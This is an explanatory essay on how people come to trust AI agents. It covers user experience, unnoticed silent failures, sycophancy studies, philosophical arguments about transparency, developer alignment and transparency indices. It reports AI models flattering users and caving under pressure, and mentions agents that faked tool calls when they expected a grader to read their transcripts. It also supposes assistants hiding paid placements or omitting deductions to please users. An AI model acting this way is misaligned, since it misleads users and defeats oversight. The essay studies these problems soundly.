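Joan has used her agent for three years and feels she knows it, so she may not think she needs test results. Some of the software practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed gave the same reason for trusting their agents. Long use can give someone very good evidence about a system, but it also changes how they feel about it in ways that have little to do with how well it works.

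### Four things called experience

Someone who trusts a system from experience may be relying on any of four things:

- successes and failures that she noticed, such as a correct wage figure or a wrong date
- familiarity, which comes from having used the system often
- satisfaction, which is how much she liked using it
- other users' reports, such as a neighbour's recommendation or an online review.

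We can tell which of these are good evidence by asking what would change if the system got worse. If Joan's agent began to misread wage slips, she would probably notice more failures, but she would be as familiar with it as before. She would be less satisfied only if the errors bothered her, and her neighbours would warn her only if they had noticed errors themselves.

Surveys of how much people use a system can't easily separate these four things. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the others. Frequent use may have built their trust. But people also use a system more when they already trust it, and some infrequent users may have cut back after getting bad answers. Students who said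 they understood how language models work trusted ChatGPT slightly less than those who didn't (3.06 against 3.35).

### Being told and seeing for oneself

A user can learn how accurate a system is from a published figure or by watching it work. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) showed that both a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe affect their trust in it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) note that observed accuracy has often had the larger effect in controlled studies.

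Ventura and colleagues ran an experiment with 418 people in the UK, who judged an AI system that looks for skin cancer. Each participant saw 15 pictures of skin lesions. Each picture came with the system's melanoma score, a second score for how reliable that prediction was, and a map of the areas that had influenced the prediction. The researchers gave five groups different introductions to the system. They also used five sets of cases, so the system was more accurate for some participants than for others.

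On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely people's trust in the predictions matched the system's performance. The introductions explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what the researchers told them beforehand.

Much of that 31% may come from how they measured calibration, mostly as the distance between a person's trust and the system's performance on the cases that person saw. Suppose the system is right on 50% of one set of cases and 70% of another, and everyone trusts it at 70% whatever they see. The distance is 20 points for everyone who saw the first set and zero for everyone who saw the second. The set of cases then explains all the variation in calibration, although nobody has learned anything from it. Trust itself is a more informative measure. The set of cases explained about 6%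 of the variation in trust and the introductions about another 5%, so the cases people saw affected their trust about as much as what they were told.

Only one introduction affected calibration fairly reliably. It disclosed a limitation of the system by showing that rotating, blurring or brightening a picture of a lesion could greatly change the prediction. The effect appeared in only three of the six analyses of people's trust in individual predictions. Examples of confident and unconfident predictions made little difference.

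The researchers found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases, although their statistical models of change over time were too unreliable to report. An improvement would have been surprising, because nobody told the participants which predictions were right.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) did give people this feedback. They asked 272 Americans to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 from details such as age, education and working hours. After each of 10 practice rounds and 40 paid ones, participants learned whether they had been right. One group worked alone, and four had help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The table compares those four groups, and its last two columns show the odds that people followed a wrong AI prediction, relative to people who saw only the prediction.

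| Shown with the AI's prediction | People's accuracy | Odds of following an error when the AI was overconfident | Odds when it was suitably unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 |
| A statement that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Its confidence in this prediction | 82.5% | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 1.9 | 0.6 |

Fifty rounds of feedback did little by themselves. People who saw only the predictions were right 79.0% of the time, compared with 78.0% for people working without the AI, and they would have done slightly better by always following it. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy raised the odds that they followed it by about 30%. The estimated increase was about the same for right and wrong predictions, so this information didn't help people choose when to rely on the AI.

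Confidence figures that varied from case to case helped people choose, but misled them when the AI was wrong and the figure was high. Behzad and colleagues had arranged for half of the AI's errors to carry a high figure, and a real system might make fewer or more overconfident errors. Feedback can teach people which signs tend to accompany errors, but the prediction alone gave them few signs to learn from.

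### Failures that nobody notices

Outside experiments, users are seldom told after each task whether the system was right, so they have to find its failures themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well 36 people with at least basic programming skills could do this. Each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and failed an automatic check in two others. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The researchers had warned participants in the instructions that the check covered only basic functions.

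In one task, for example, the agent had to write a program to calculate how much a club member owed, but its program ignored refunds. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen the mistake, because the balance should have been zero.

Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. They recognised another four but could not fix them. The success rate ranged from 8% to 75%, depending on the task.

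People who missed a defect were usually confident in their solution, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where a defect remained (79%). In the first half of the experiment, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. The time they spent was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect, at 10.8 minutes for defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they didn't.

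In 65 of the 71 cases the programmers did more than run the automatic check, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have revealed the defect. Many others reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. A programmer who did this would remember checking the code and finding nothing wrong, and might count the task as a success for the agent.

The effect on a user's view of the system is simple to calculate, if we assume she never mistakes a success for a failure:

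> failure rate she sees = true failure rate × share of failures she notices

If an agent fails at 20 of 100 tasks and a user notices only half of the failures, the agent will seem to her to be right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If she then sees no failures in 30 uses, the upper limit on the failure rate is 19%, instead of the 9.5% it would be if she noticed every failure.

She could correct for this if she knew what share of failures she notices, but she can't count the ones she missed. To estimate that share, she would need someone to thoroughly recheck a random sample of the work. An interface that links the agent's claims to its log could make the recheck quicker, though the checker would still have to know what to look for.

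Silent failures can also make a worse system look better. Suppose one agent fails at 6% of tasks, always with an error message. Another fails at 15%, but its failures look like finished work and the user notices only one in five. She sees failure rates of 6% and 3%, so she prefers the second agent. A developer who fixes only the problems that customers complain about could create the same illusion, because the visible failures would disappear first.

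### How success reduces checking

Users may notice a smaller share of a system's failures as they get used to it. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI about times they accepted its output without much thought. One had examined the work carefully at first, but explained, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Automation researchers call this complacency. People monitor a reliable machine less closely, so they are less likely to catch its rare failures.

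A visible failure may restore people's attention only briefly. When a silent defect came immediately after a task with a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%), though the second figure comes from only six people. Overall, participants were about as likely to fix a silent defect before they had seen a visible failure as afterwards (39% compared with 40%). The researchers regard the result as suggestive.

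Checking less is often sensible. Several interviewees saved their checking for important work, and someone who checked everything an agent did would gain little from using it. But a user who checks less also sees fewer failures, and may take that as a reason to check even less.

Suppose an agent does 100 tasks a month and fails at 10 of them, and its user catches 80% of the failures among the tasks she checks. In the first month she checks all 100 tasks and finds about eight failures. In the second month she checks 25 tasks, chosen at random, and finds about two. If she doesn't account for checking fewer tasks, the agent will seem to have become four times as reliable. She may then decide that checking ten tasks is enough for the third month.

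She can avoid this mistake by counting failures as a share of the tasks she checked, which is 8% in both months. But few people keep such a count, and it works only if she chooses the tasks at random. If she checks only those that look suspicious, the share will depend on how well she guesses which tasks failed.

### Familiarity without new evidence

People may come to think better of a system just because they keep using it. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about personal relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another group's used answers from a questionnaire, and a third group's had no personal information.

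In all three groups, people rated the chatbot as more competent and useful as the days went by, and felt closer to it. Personalisation made no significant difference to these trends. The third group's chatbot kept no information from one day to the next, so it couldn't have improved by getting to know them. Ratings of the appropriateness of its replies stayed level, which also suggests that the conversations weren't getting better.

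The most likely explanation for the rise in ratings is repeated exposure, as Akbulut and colleagues argue. The participants may also have had some reason to raise their ratings, for example if they tried the chatbot's advice and it worked, but five days is a short time to learn whether advice about a strained friendship was good. Each day also had a different topic, and some topics may have suited the chatbot better than others.

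Trust can rise within a single session. In *Authorship Drift* (2026), people's trust in an AI writing assistant rose by an average of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale with each turn of the conversation, while their belief in their own ability fell by about the same amount. Trust rose mainly among people who started with little, so some of them may have been correcting an unfair first impression. Participants' loss of confidence in themselves is harder to justify by evidence about the assistant, and it could lead them to accept more of its suggestions.

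People who use chatbots for emotional support may value familiarity for its own sake. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) studied 24 frequent users through diaries, chat transcripts and interviews, and identified familiarity from personalisation as a source of trust. They also noticed that the chatbots' personal, positive and persuasive language seemed to discourage users from remembering they were talking to a machine.

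Familiarity has practical benefits, since someone who has used an agent for a year may give it clearer instructions and so get better results. But in the programming experiment, participants who often delegated work to AI agents were no better at fixing silent defects than those who seldom did. Skill in the programming language mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Joan may likewise have learned much about using her agent over three years, but very little about tax.

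### Assistants that please their users

A user's satisfaction is good evidence that an assistant has done well when the task is to please the user. If Joan asks for a birthday poem and loves the result, the assistant has succeeded. But if she wants a correct tax return or an honest opinion, it can please her and still fail. Flattery is the clearest example. Researchers call the tendency of AI models to flatter and agree with users "sycophancy".

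In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified. People who got the version that treated their actions as justified rated its capability and reliability 8% higher and its moral qualities 9% higher, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

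Neither version of the AI in this experiment was set up to judge the conflict on its merits, because one had to flatter users and the other had to disapprove of them. Users may have had good reason to distrust the disapproving version, so another of the paper's experiments is more informative. In that experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes and were asked to imagine being the person whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Some read an AI response that agreed with the community, and others read one that took the person's side. The second group still trusted the AI about 6% more.

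In *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues reported three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. Users didn't seem to recognise the AI's flattery. In their comments, they used words such as "objective" and "fair" to describe the flattering AI about as often as people used them to describe the other version.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini without instructions and with instructions that made it objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. All four versions scored 53% to 54% on a test of general knowledge. In another test, a simulated user kept challenging their answers. The objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers right, the version without instructions with 59.6% and the strongly flattering one with 8.7%.

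Two hundred people then each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. They gave the objective version an average of 3.73 out of 5 for trust and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.26 and 4.41 for the ordinary one. The flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. On one set of two-choice questions, it took the user's side 72% of the time, whereas a neutral assistant would do so about half the time.

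The participants discussed opinions and had no chance to see which version stood by a correct answer under pressure, so these results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. For the same reason, their ratings are poor evidence of reliability. They trusted the more reliable version less than the ordinary one without having seen the difference in accuracy. The instructions may have changed both the assistant's tone and its willingness to disagree, so Naveed and Fain can't tell which of the two people disliked.

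In a separate study, 198 people used the same assistants for feedback on two emails. The quality of their final drafts didn't differ significantly between versions of the assistant, even though some versions had received low ratings.

High ratings are even weaker evidence when developers train models to earn them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. Cheng and colleagues argue that training on immediate satisfaction may make models flatter users more, and that developers have little incentive to stop it because people return to assistants that flatter them.

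### What other users can add

Other people's reports give a user more cases than she could collect herself, but those people may have missed the same failures. Suppose 100 of Joan's neighbours have each used the agent for two returns, and none has heard from the tax authority. Even if all 200 returns contained a mistake that only an examiner would find, there would be about a 49% chance that none of the neighbours would have heard anything, at the average rate of examination. The likelihood ratio is about 2, which is better than the 1.007 from Joan's own two returns but still very little evidence from 200 returns.

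One neighbour who had paid an accountant to recheck her return could tell Joan more about errors of this kind than all the others together. Reports of particular failures are also more useful than general praise such as "it was so easy". If a neighbour complains that the agent counted a receipt twice, Joan can check her own return for the same mistake.

Reports also come from a self-selected group. Satisfied customers may recommend an agent while disappointed ones stop using it, or the angriest may write most of the reviews. Joan can't work out a failure rate from recommendations or reviews without knowing how many people reported nothing.

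### Where experience teaches well

Experience is most reliable when the user finds out quickly and clearly whether the system succeeded. Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed a student who had begun to trust ChatGPT for gathering information, until he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. He could discover this without understanding how language models work. The students they surveyed trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and citations were among the tasks they trusted it with least. That fits the idea that people learn most about a system where they can check its work, although the survey can't show how the students formed these views.

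Users can also learn from experience what they are willing to let a system do. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, one of which was to write and send an email to a professor. The agent sent the email without showing it to the students first, and all 20 mentioned this when the researchers asked what had been confusing or risky. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good.

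Their average trust was 3.10 out of 5 for this task and between 3.80 and 3.95 for the others. They rated their wish for the agent to ask before acting at 4.65, compared with at most 2.85 for the other tasks. A manual could have told them that the agent sends emails without a preview, but some might not have known how much they would mind until it happened. They kept the lesson specific and didn't demand approval before the agent searched a folder or compared job offers.

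Feedback can also improve people's checking. Halfway through the programming experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks led them to recognise the defect in 54% of cases, up from 31%. Every participant saw their results, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. Their confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

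A user's own experience has an advantage over most published tests because it comes from her own tasks, documents and way of asking. No published document could list every oddity of Joan's receipts, so she needs to check whether the agent has handled them correctly. She can do this by giving it a task whose answer she already knows.

For example, she could start a trial return, upload both a photograph and a scan of the same $10 receipt, and see whether the expenses come to $10 or $20. This would take a few minutes and require no knowledge of tax law. She would learn little about the rest of her return from a total of $10, but if it were $20, she would immediately recheck the receipts for her piano lessons.

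## Whether transparency supports trust or replaces it

When Joan uploads a $10 receipt twice to see what her agent does, she seems to show that she doesn't trust it. Philosophers have raised the more general worry that if trusting means not checking, and transparency helps people check, then transparency can't be a basis for trust. Transparency might still be worth having, because Joan doesn't need to trust a figure she can verify herself. But developers who publish logs and explanations to win trust would be pursuing the wrong goal.

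### The argument that checking excludes trust

In *Trust*, Baier (1991) describes trust as "an alternative to vigilance and reliance on the threat of sanctions". Someone who trusts another person lets them decide how to look after something and waits a while before asking how it went.

O'Neill (2002) writes in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust." The text comes from her Reith Lectures, a series of BBC talks in which she questioned whether audits, targets and published information would restore the British public's trust in its institutions.

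These ideas suggest the following argument:

1. To trust someone with a task is to forgo checking how they do it.
2. Transparency gives people the means to check and invites them to do so.
3. The more people can see for themselves, the less they need to trust.
4. Transparency therefore replaces trust and cannot support it.

Baier and O'Neill supply the ideas behind the first and third premises, but neither accepts the conclusion. Duenser and Douglas report the view that transparency may be more useful for managing a lack of trust than for creating trust, which is closer to the conclusion. On this view, people who ask for transparency want more control, and the more control they have, the less they need to trust.

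### Checking some things and trusting others

The first premise is too strong, because people usually trust and check at the same time. Baier says we typically trust a person on some matters and check carefully on others. A builder may refuse to finish the job if her client stands over her and queries every move. But it is also unhealthy if the client is so afraid of insulting her that he won't mention a simple miscount. With a new babysitter, a surprise visit would be offensive, but a phone call arranged in advance would be sensible.

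Joan has less reason than the client to hold back from checking, since an AI agent has no professional pride to wound. Her main drawback is the time it takes.

Checks can also come before trust and justify it. If the trial return correctly counts the $10 receipt once, Joan has some reason to stop worrying about duplicates until the agent changes. Even a climber who no longer questions her rope may have tested it thoroughly first.

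Partial checks also leave users relying on the agent for everything they didn't check. Suppose Joan picks 5 of her 15 pictures of receipts at random and compares each with the amount the agent recorded. All five match, because the agent read every picture correctly. She could notice the duplicate only if both pictures of the $310 receipt were among her five, and the chance of that is 5/15 × 4/14, or about 10%.

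### Being able to check

The best objection to the second premise is that people may not check a chatbot's claims even when they can. Most people who see links to sources never open them, so a chatbot can disclose a lot about its sources without its users becoming vigilant.

Being able to check a service's record can give people a reason to trust it even if they never check. Suppose 90% of careful tax services publish a full record of their errors, but only 30% of careless ones do, because the careless ones fear that someone will read it. Careful services are then three times as likely to publish, so publication is evidence that a service is careful. This depends on some people reading the records. Otherwise, careless services would have nothing to fear from publishing, and the ratio would fall from 3 towards 1.

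O'Neill herself argues that "well-placed trust grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance." For that, people need to be able to trace a claim to its source, question it and see how well it holds up. She objects to large amounts of information that nobody can assess, and to checks that add nothing, such as reading a second copy of the same newspaper. She also thinks deception damages trust more than secrecy does. Family members often trust each other deeply without disclosing everything about their finances or health.

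### What transparency leaves to trust

The third premise is true of a figure that Joan has fully verified. If she adds up the receipts herself, she no longer needs to trust the agent's total. But she can't verify everything. To check her taxable benefits she has to trust the worksheet, and to use an action log she has to trust the software that recorded it. O'Neill makes the same point about institutions, arguing that every guarantee is incomplete, so "at some point we just have to trust". Auditors check accounts and examiners check students, but someone has to trust the auditors and examiners.

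Duenser and Douglas point out that a user who reads an explanation of an AI system still has to trust the developer to have represented it accurately, though she needs less of that trust if she can see the system's actual operation. Transparency can therefore reduce how much she has to take on trust, and change whom or what she has to trust, without removing the need for trust altogether.

O'Neill also observes that public trust seemed to fall in the same years that openness increased. This is weak evidence that openness reduces trust, because the two trends could have had separate causes and openness may have exposed conduct that deserved distrust. O'Neill also doubts that trust had fallen. The evidence came mostly from opinion polls, and she points out that people who tell pollsters they distrust the water companies still drink tap water when they could buy bottled.

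### How having to explain changes the work

Transparency can also make people less candid. O'Neill warns that they may "massage the truth" if they know that everything they write will become public. A head teacher, for example, may write a reference so bland that an employer learns nothing from it.

Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that the damage can go further and change what experts do. He is mainly concerned with experts who have to justify their work to the general public. His argument has four steps:

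1. Public transparency requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts can't understand many of the experts' actual reasons.
3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can understand.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

A skilled paediatrician may see at a glance that a baby needs urgent attention, based on a combination of skin tone, movement and eye contact that she couldn't fully put into words. If she could act only on reasons she could explain to anyone, she would have to work more like a beginner.

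Nguyen describes three effects of this pressure, from mildest to most serious. In deception, experts act as before but invent reasons for the public. In limitation, they take only actions they can justify publicly. In guidance, they begin to choose their actions on the basis of the public reasons. He illustrates the last two with the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency that Congress criticised because plays it had funded did badly at the box office. Under limitation, its staff would rule out plays unlikely to sell enough tickets, then choose the best of the rest. Under guidance, they would choose the plays likely to sell the most.

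One objection is that outsiders could judge results and leave the methods to the experts. Nguyen agrees that this works when outsiders can recognise a good result, such as a bridge that doesn't fall down. But outsiders may choose a poor measure. For years Charity Navigator, which rates charities for donors, relied heavily on how little each charity spent on running costs. Charities competed for better ratings by cutting those costs, sometimes until they had too few staff to work well.

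Another objection is that other experts could do the checking. Nguyen thinks this is gentler, but the public then has to trust those experts. It also doesn't help much if nobody is looking at the moment. A network of street cameras is surveillance even if the police watch the recordings only after a crime, because people know that someone could watch them. Whether someone actually checks or only could check therefore matters more to the person who might check than to the person being watched.

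Nguyen still favours some transparency, because it exposes corruption and bias, and because outsiders sometimes understand what is at stake better than the experts do. For example, developers of software that predicts reoffending are not usually experts on fairness. He recommends occasional checks that help people build better relationships of trust, instead of constant monitoring that replaces trust.

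Nguyen's evidence concerns people and institutions, and how far his argument applies to AI is an open question. If developers reward an agent for explanations that users like, training could exert the same kind of pressure even if the agent doesn't feel watched. The agents that faked tool calls when they expected a grader to read their transcripts were doing something like Nguyen's deception. An agent could also learn limitation. For example, Joan may be entitled to deduct part of the heating bill for the room where she teaches, but an agent trained to claim only what customers readily understand might omit the deduction because the rules take too long to explain.

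### When nobody can find an explanation

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that explanation sometimes fails even when everyone is honest and willing, and that people then have to trust the system if they want to use its output.

They model explanation as a search. To explain something new, the explainer has to look through the concepts they know for one the listener also knows, and build from there. For example, an engineer explaining a diagnostic system to a doctor might start with the mathematics and fail. The system combines the judgements of many simple models, so the engineer would do better to compare it to seeking second opinions, but she may not think of this in the time the doctor has.

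In the simplest version of the model, the explainer tries concepts one at a time without knowing which are shared:

> expected number of attempts = concepts the explainer knows ÷ (shared concepts + 1)

Greater knowledge can make a system harder to understand. If an explainer knows 300 concepts, 10 of which the listener also knows, and tries them at random without repeating any, it takes about 27 attempts on average to reach a shared one. If the explainer knows 3,000 concepts and the same 10 are shared, it takes about 273.

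Each attempt also takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less in common than the explainer hoped. Suppose she at first considers every possible number of shared concepts equally likely. Her first attempt then has a 50% chance of success. The chance falls to about a third after one failure and about a quarter after two. If the time spent on each attempt is worth 30% as much as a successful explanation, she should give up after two failures. If they in fact shared 20 of her 300 concepts, she would give up about 87% of the time, even though a good explanation existed.

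In the model, the explainer never asks what the listener knows, which makes the search harder than it often is in practice. A chatbot could ask Joan whether she can work out a percentage, then use the worksheet to explain her taxable benefits. But the model assumes that every concept connects directly to every other. Truong and colleagues point out that this makes its search easier than real ones.

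Even if the model is right about explanation, it doesn't follow that trust in an unexplained output is justified. Suppose one tax agent gets 99% of returns right and another gets 60% right. Neither can explain its work to Joan, so the lack of an explanation doesn't help her tell which one she has. She would need to trust either agent to use its return without checking, but she would have good reason to do so only with the first.

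Truong and colleagues recognise the danger of misplaced trust. They recommend that developers build verifiable track records, and compare this to how people trust calculators because calculators have consistently given correct answers. A good record can justify trust without an explanation, as computational reliabilism also implies. The record then matters more because there is no explanation to rely on.

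Trust isn't strictly unavoidable either. Joan could reject the return, pay an accountant to check it or verify the most important figures herself. If her employer required her to use a system at work, she might have to rely on it, but she could still distrust it. O'Neill notes that when people have no alternative, their behaviour is poor evidence of whether they trust.

Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for explanation, because someone who merely accepts a result can't easily adapt it or apply it elsewhere. They also worry that users could come to trust a language model because of plausible but false explanations, and then ask for fewer explanations later. Trust does have one advantage in their model, because a person who accepted only what she could connect to her existing beliefs would have coherent beliefs but might miss a lot that was new to her.

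### People who admit to using AI

Disclosure can lower trust in the person who makes it. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) found that people who disclosed using AI in their work were consistently trusted less. This happened whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, however they worded it, and even when others already knew about the AI use. The research included 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, on tasks ranging from communication to data analysis and art, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*.

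These experiments measured trust in the person, not in the AI system. If Joan's accountant told her he had used an AI agent for her tax return, she might trust him less because she thought he should have done the work himself, even if her opinion of the agent stayed the same. The results therefore don't show that people trust an AI system less when they see its sources, its confidence or a log of its actions.

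Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss of trust mainly to legitimacy: people see using AI as less proper. The loss was smaller among participants who liked technology and thought AI was accurate, but it didn't disappear. Some of the loss may be reasonable, for example if a client is paying for the accountant's own judgement. But if an accountant checks the AI agent's work carefully and produces better returns with it, clients who trust him less are making a mistake.

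Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) report in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* that other studies have found similar penalties for disclosing AI use in news, but mixed effects in advertising. They note that the evidence comes only from American, Dutch and British participants. The penalty may also fade as AI becomes more common.

Schilke and Reimann also found that people lost more trust when a third party exposed their use of AI than when they disclosed it themselves. This is a reason to disclose, but it may not be enough. Suppose an accountant would lose 10 points of a client's trust by disclosing and 25 by being found out. If he cared only about keeping her trust, he would do better to stay silent whenever the chance of exposure was below 40%. Clients would then trust most secretive accountants more than honest ones.

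### When less trust is a success

Baier suggests that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. By extension, it should survive the parties learning what it rests on. Joan's trust in her agent rests largely on not hearing from the tax authority for two years. If she learned how seldom the authority examines returns, she might trust the agent less. This would be an improvement even if her new return were correct, because she would no longer treat not hearing from the authority as strong evidence.

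A fall in average trust doesn't show whether a disclosure has helped. Suppose an agent gets 80% of its answers right, and users at first give every answer 90% trust. The table shows four ways a disclosure could lower their average trust.

| After the disclosure | Trust in right answers | Trust in wrong answers | Average trust | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users learn the agent's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% | Calibrated, but no better at spotting errors |
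| Users see evidence that exposes many errors | 90% | 40% | 80% | Calibrated and much better at spotting errors |
| Users see misleading confidence scores | 75% | 100% | 80% | Calibrated on average, but worse at spotting errors |
| Users see an alarming general warning | 60% | 60% | 60% | Too distrustful, and no better at spotting errors |

A survey of average trust would give the same result for the first three disclosures, even though the second would help users most and the third would harm them.

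Too much distrust can be harmless or harmful, depending on what people do next. If an alarming warning made Joan add up her receipts again, she would lose a few minutes and might find the $310 mistake. But if she abandoned the agent and prepared the whole return by hand, she might make more mistakes than the agent did.

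## Trust in the developers and in those who check them

Nearly all the evidence Joan has about her agent came from the company that sells it. The company chose which tax rules to show her, wrote the software that records the agent's steps, and decides when to change the model. She can check a few figures herself, but for everything else she has to trust the company or someone who has checked it.

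### Competence and alignment

Manzini and colleagues argue that users place trust in both an AI assistant and its developer, and that both need to be competent and aligned with the user. Being competent means being able to do what they are supposed to do, and being aligned means serving the user's values and interests. All six researchers worked at Google, which develops AI assistants.

One of their examples is a travel assistant that seems to book holidays like a trusted friend, but is designed to favour hotels and airlines that have paid for this. Suppose Elena uses such an assistant to find a hotel in Rome. She would be trusting it and its developer in four ways.

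| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It understands her request and books the right room | It ranks hotels by what she wants |
| Developer | It tests the assistant properly and keeps her card details safe | It wants her to get the best hotel, even if another would pay more |

If the assistant reads "04/05" as 5 April when Elena meant 4 May, it lacks competence. If it has learned to recommend hotels with flattering photographs because earlier users rated those suggestions highly, it is misaligned by accident. The developer lacks competence if it never tested what happens when a hotel cancels. Elena might see no sign of this, since her own booking could go well.

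Paid placement is a failure of the developer's alignment, and it is the hardest of the four for Elena to discover. Suppose two hotels suit her equally well. One costs €160 a night, while the other costs €180 and pays the developer €30 for each booking. The assistant lists the more expensive one first, and she pays €80 more for four nights. It has interpreted her request correctly and works as the developer intended. The prices are correct, and a log would show that it searched both hotels. A more competent assistant could cost her more, because it could better predict how much extra she would pay before looking elsewhere.

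Manzini and colleagues propose that users have evidence at three levels. At the level of the assistant's design, Elena's developer could build a ranking program that has no information about payments, and test whether users understand its results. At the level of organisational practice, it could publish a rule on commissions and have a separate internal team look for breaches. At the level of outside governance, an auditor or regulator could inspect the contracts with hotels and penalise hidden payments.

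They think design and internal practice are insufficient because developers can't foresee every use and have commercial interests. They also note that companies improve their reputations as soon as they sign up to a commitment, but often suffer little if they break it. Outside governance is difficult when one company makes a travel app and another makes its underlying model, since each may blame the other for a failure.

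This kind of evidence can partly replace trust. Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust from confidence, which rests on rules and sanctions instead of beliefs about someone's motives. If a heavy fine made hidden payments unprofitable, Elena could be confident in the ranking without an opinion of the company's character.

### Whether outside checks only move the question

One objection is that Elena now has to trust the auditor instead of the company, and she doesn't know whether the auditor is honest either. O'Neill had made the same point about auditors.

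The new question may still be easier to answer. Suppose an auditor clears 95% of the companies that don't take payments and 20% of those that do. Its approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4.75, which is good evidence that a company doesn't take payments. If the auditor depends on its clients' fees and clears 90% of the companies that take payments, the ratio falls to about 1.06. Elena can't inspect the hotel contracts, but she can find out who pays the auditor and whether it has ever published a bad report. She can stop checking once she reaches a checker she has good reason to rely on.

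Another objection is that "aligned with the user's interests" is too vague for anyone to certify. Manzini and colleagues leave open whose interests an assistant should serve when a user's wishes would harm her or somebody else, but they ask developers to make verifiable claims, precise enough for outsiders to prove them false, such as "payments don't affect our ranking" rather than "we put travellers first". In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) likewise make falsifiability, along with competence, a condition of trust in AI agents that supply knowledge. They also call for technical systems that track where information came from.

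### What developers publish

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products depend on. In December 2025 the average was 40 out of 100, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025), down from 58 in the previous edition. The two editions covered different companies and used somewhat different questions, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became more secretive.

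xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI, in an article with the same title, reports that they share no information about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks. The five companies in the index that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, came in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that major companies want to avoid an especially low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

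Consumers seem to be told less than business customers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found that companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclosed far more than the rest. The four companies in this group averaged around five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing the resources used to build their models, such as data. Business customers may be better able to demand this information than someone like Elena who downloads an app.

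A high score shows that a company discloses a lot, not that its products work or that it treats users fairly. The information also comes largely from the companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* explains that seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports and the Index team prepared the other six. The reports cover models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have since overtaken.

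Some developers also publish guidelines for their models' behaviour. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidelines, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. If OpenAI's assistant hid a paid placement from Elena, she could point out that it had broken a published standard. But the Model Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so it isn't evidence that they do. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed guidance on style, reasoning that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. That may well produce better answers, but outsiders can test a specific rule more easily than a value such as care.

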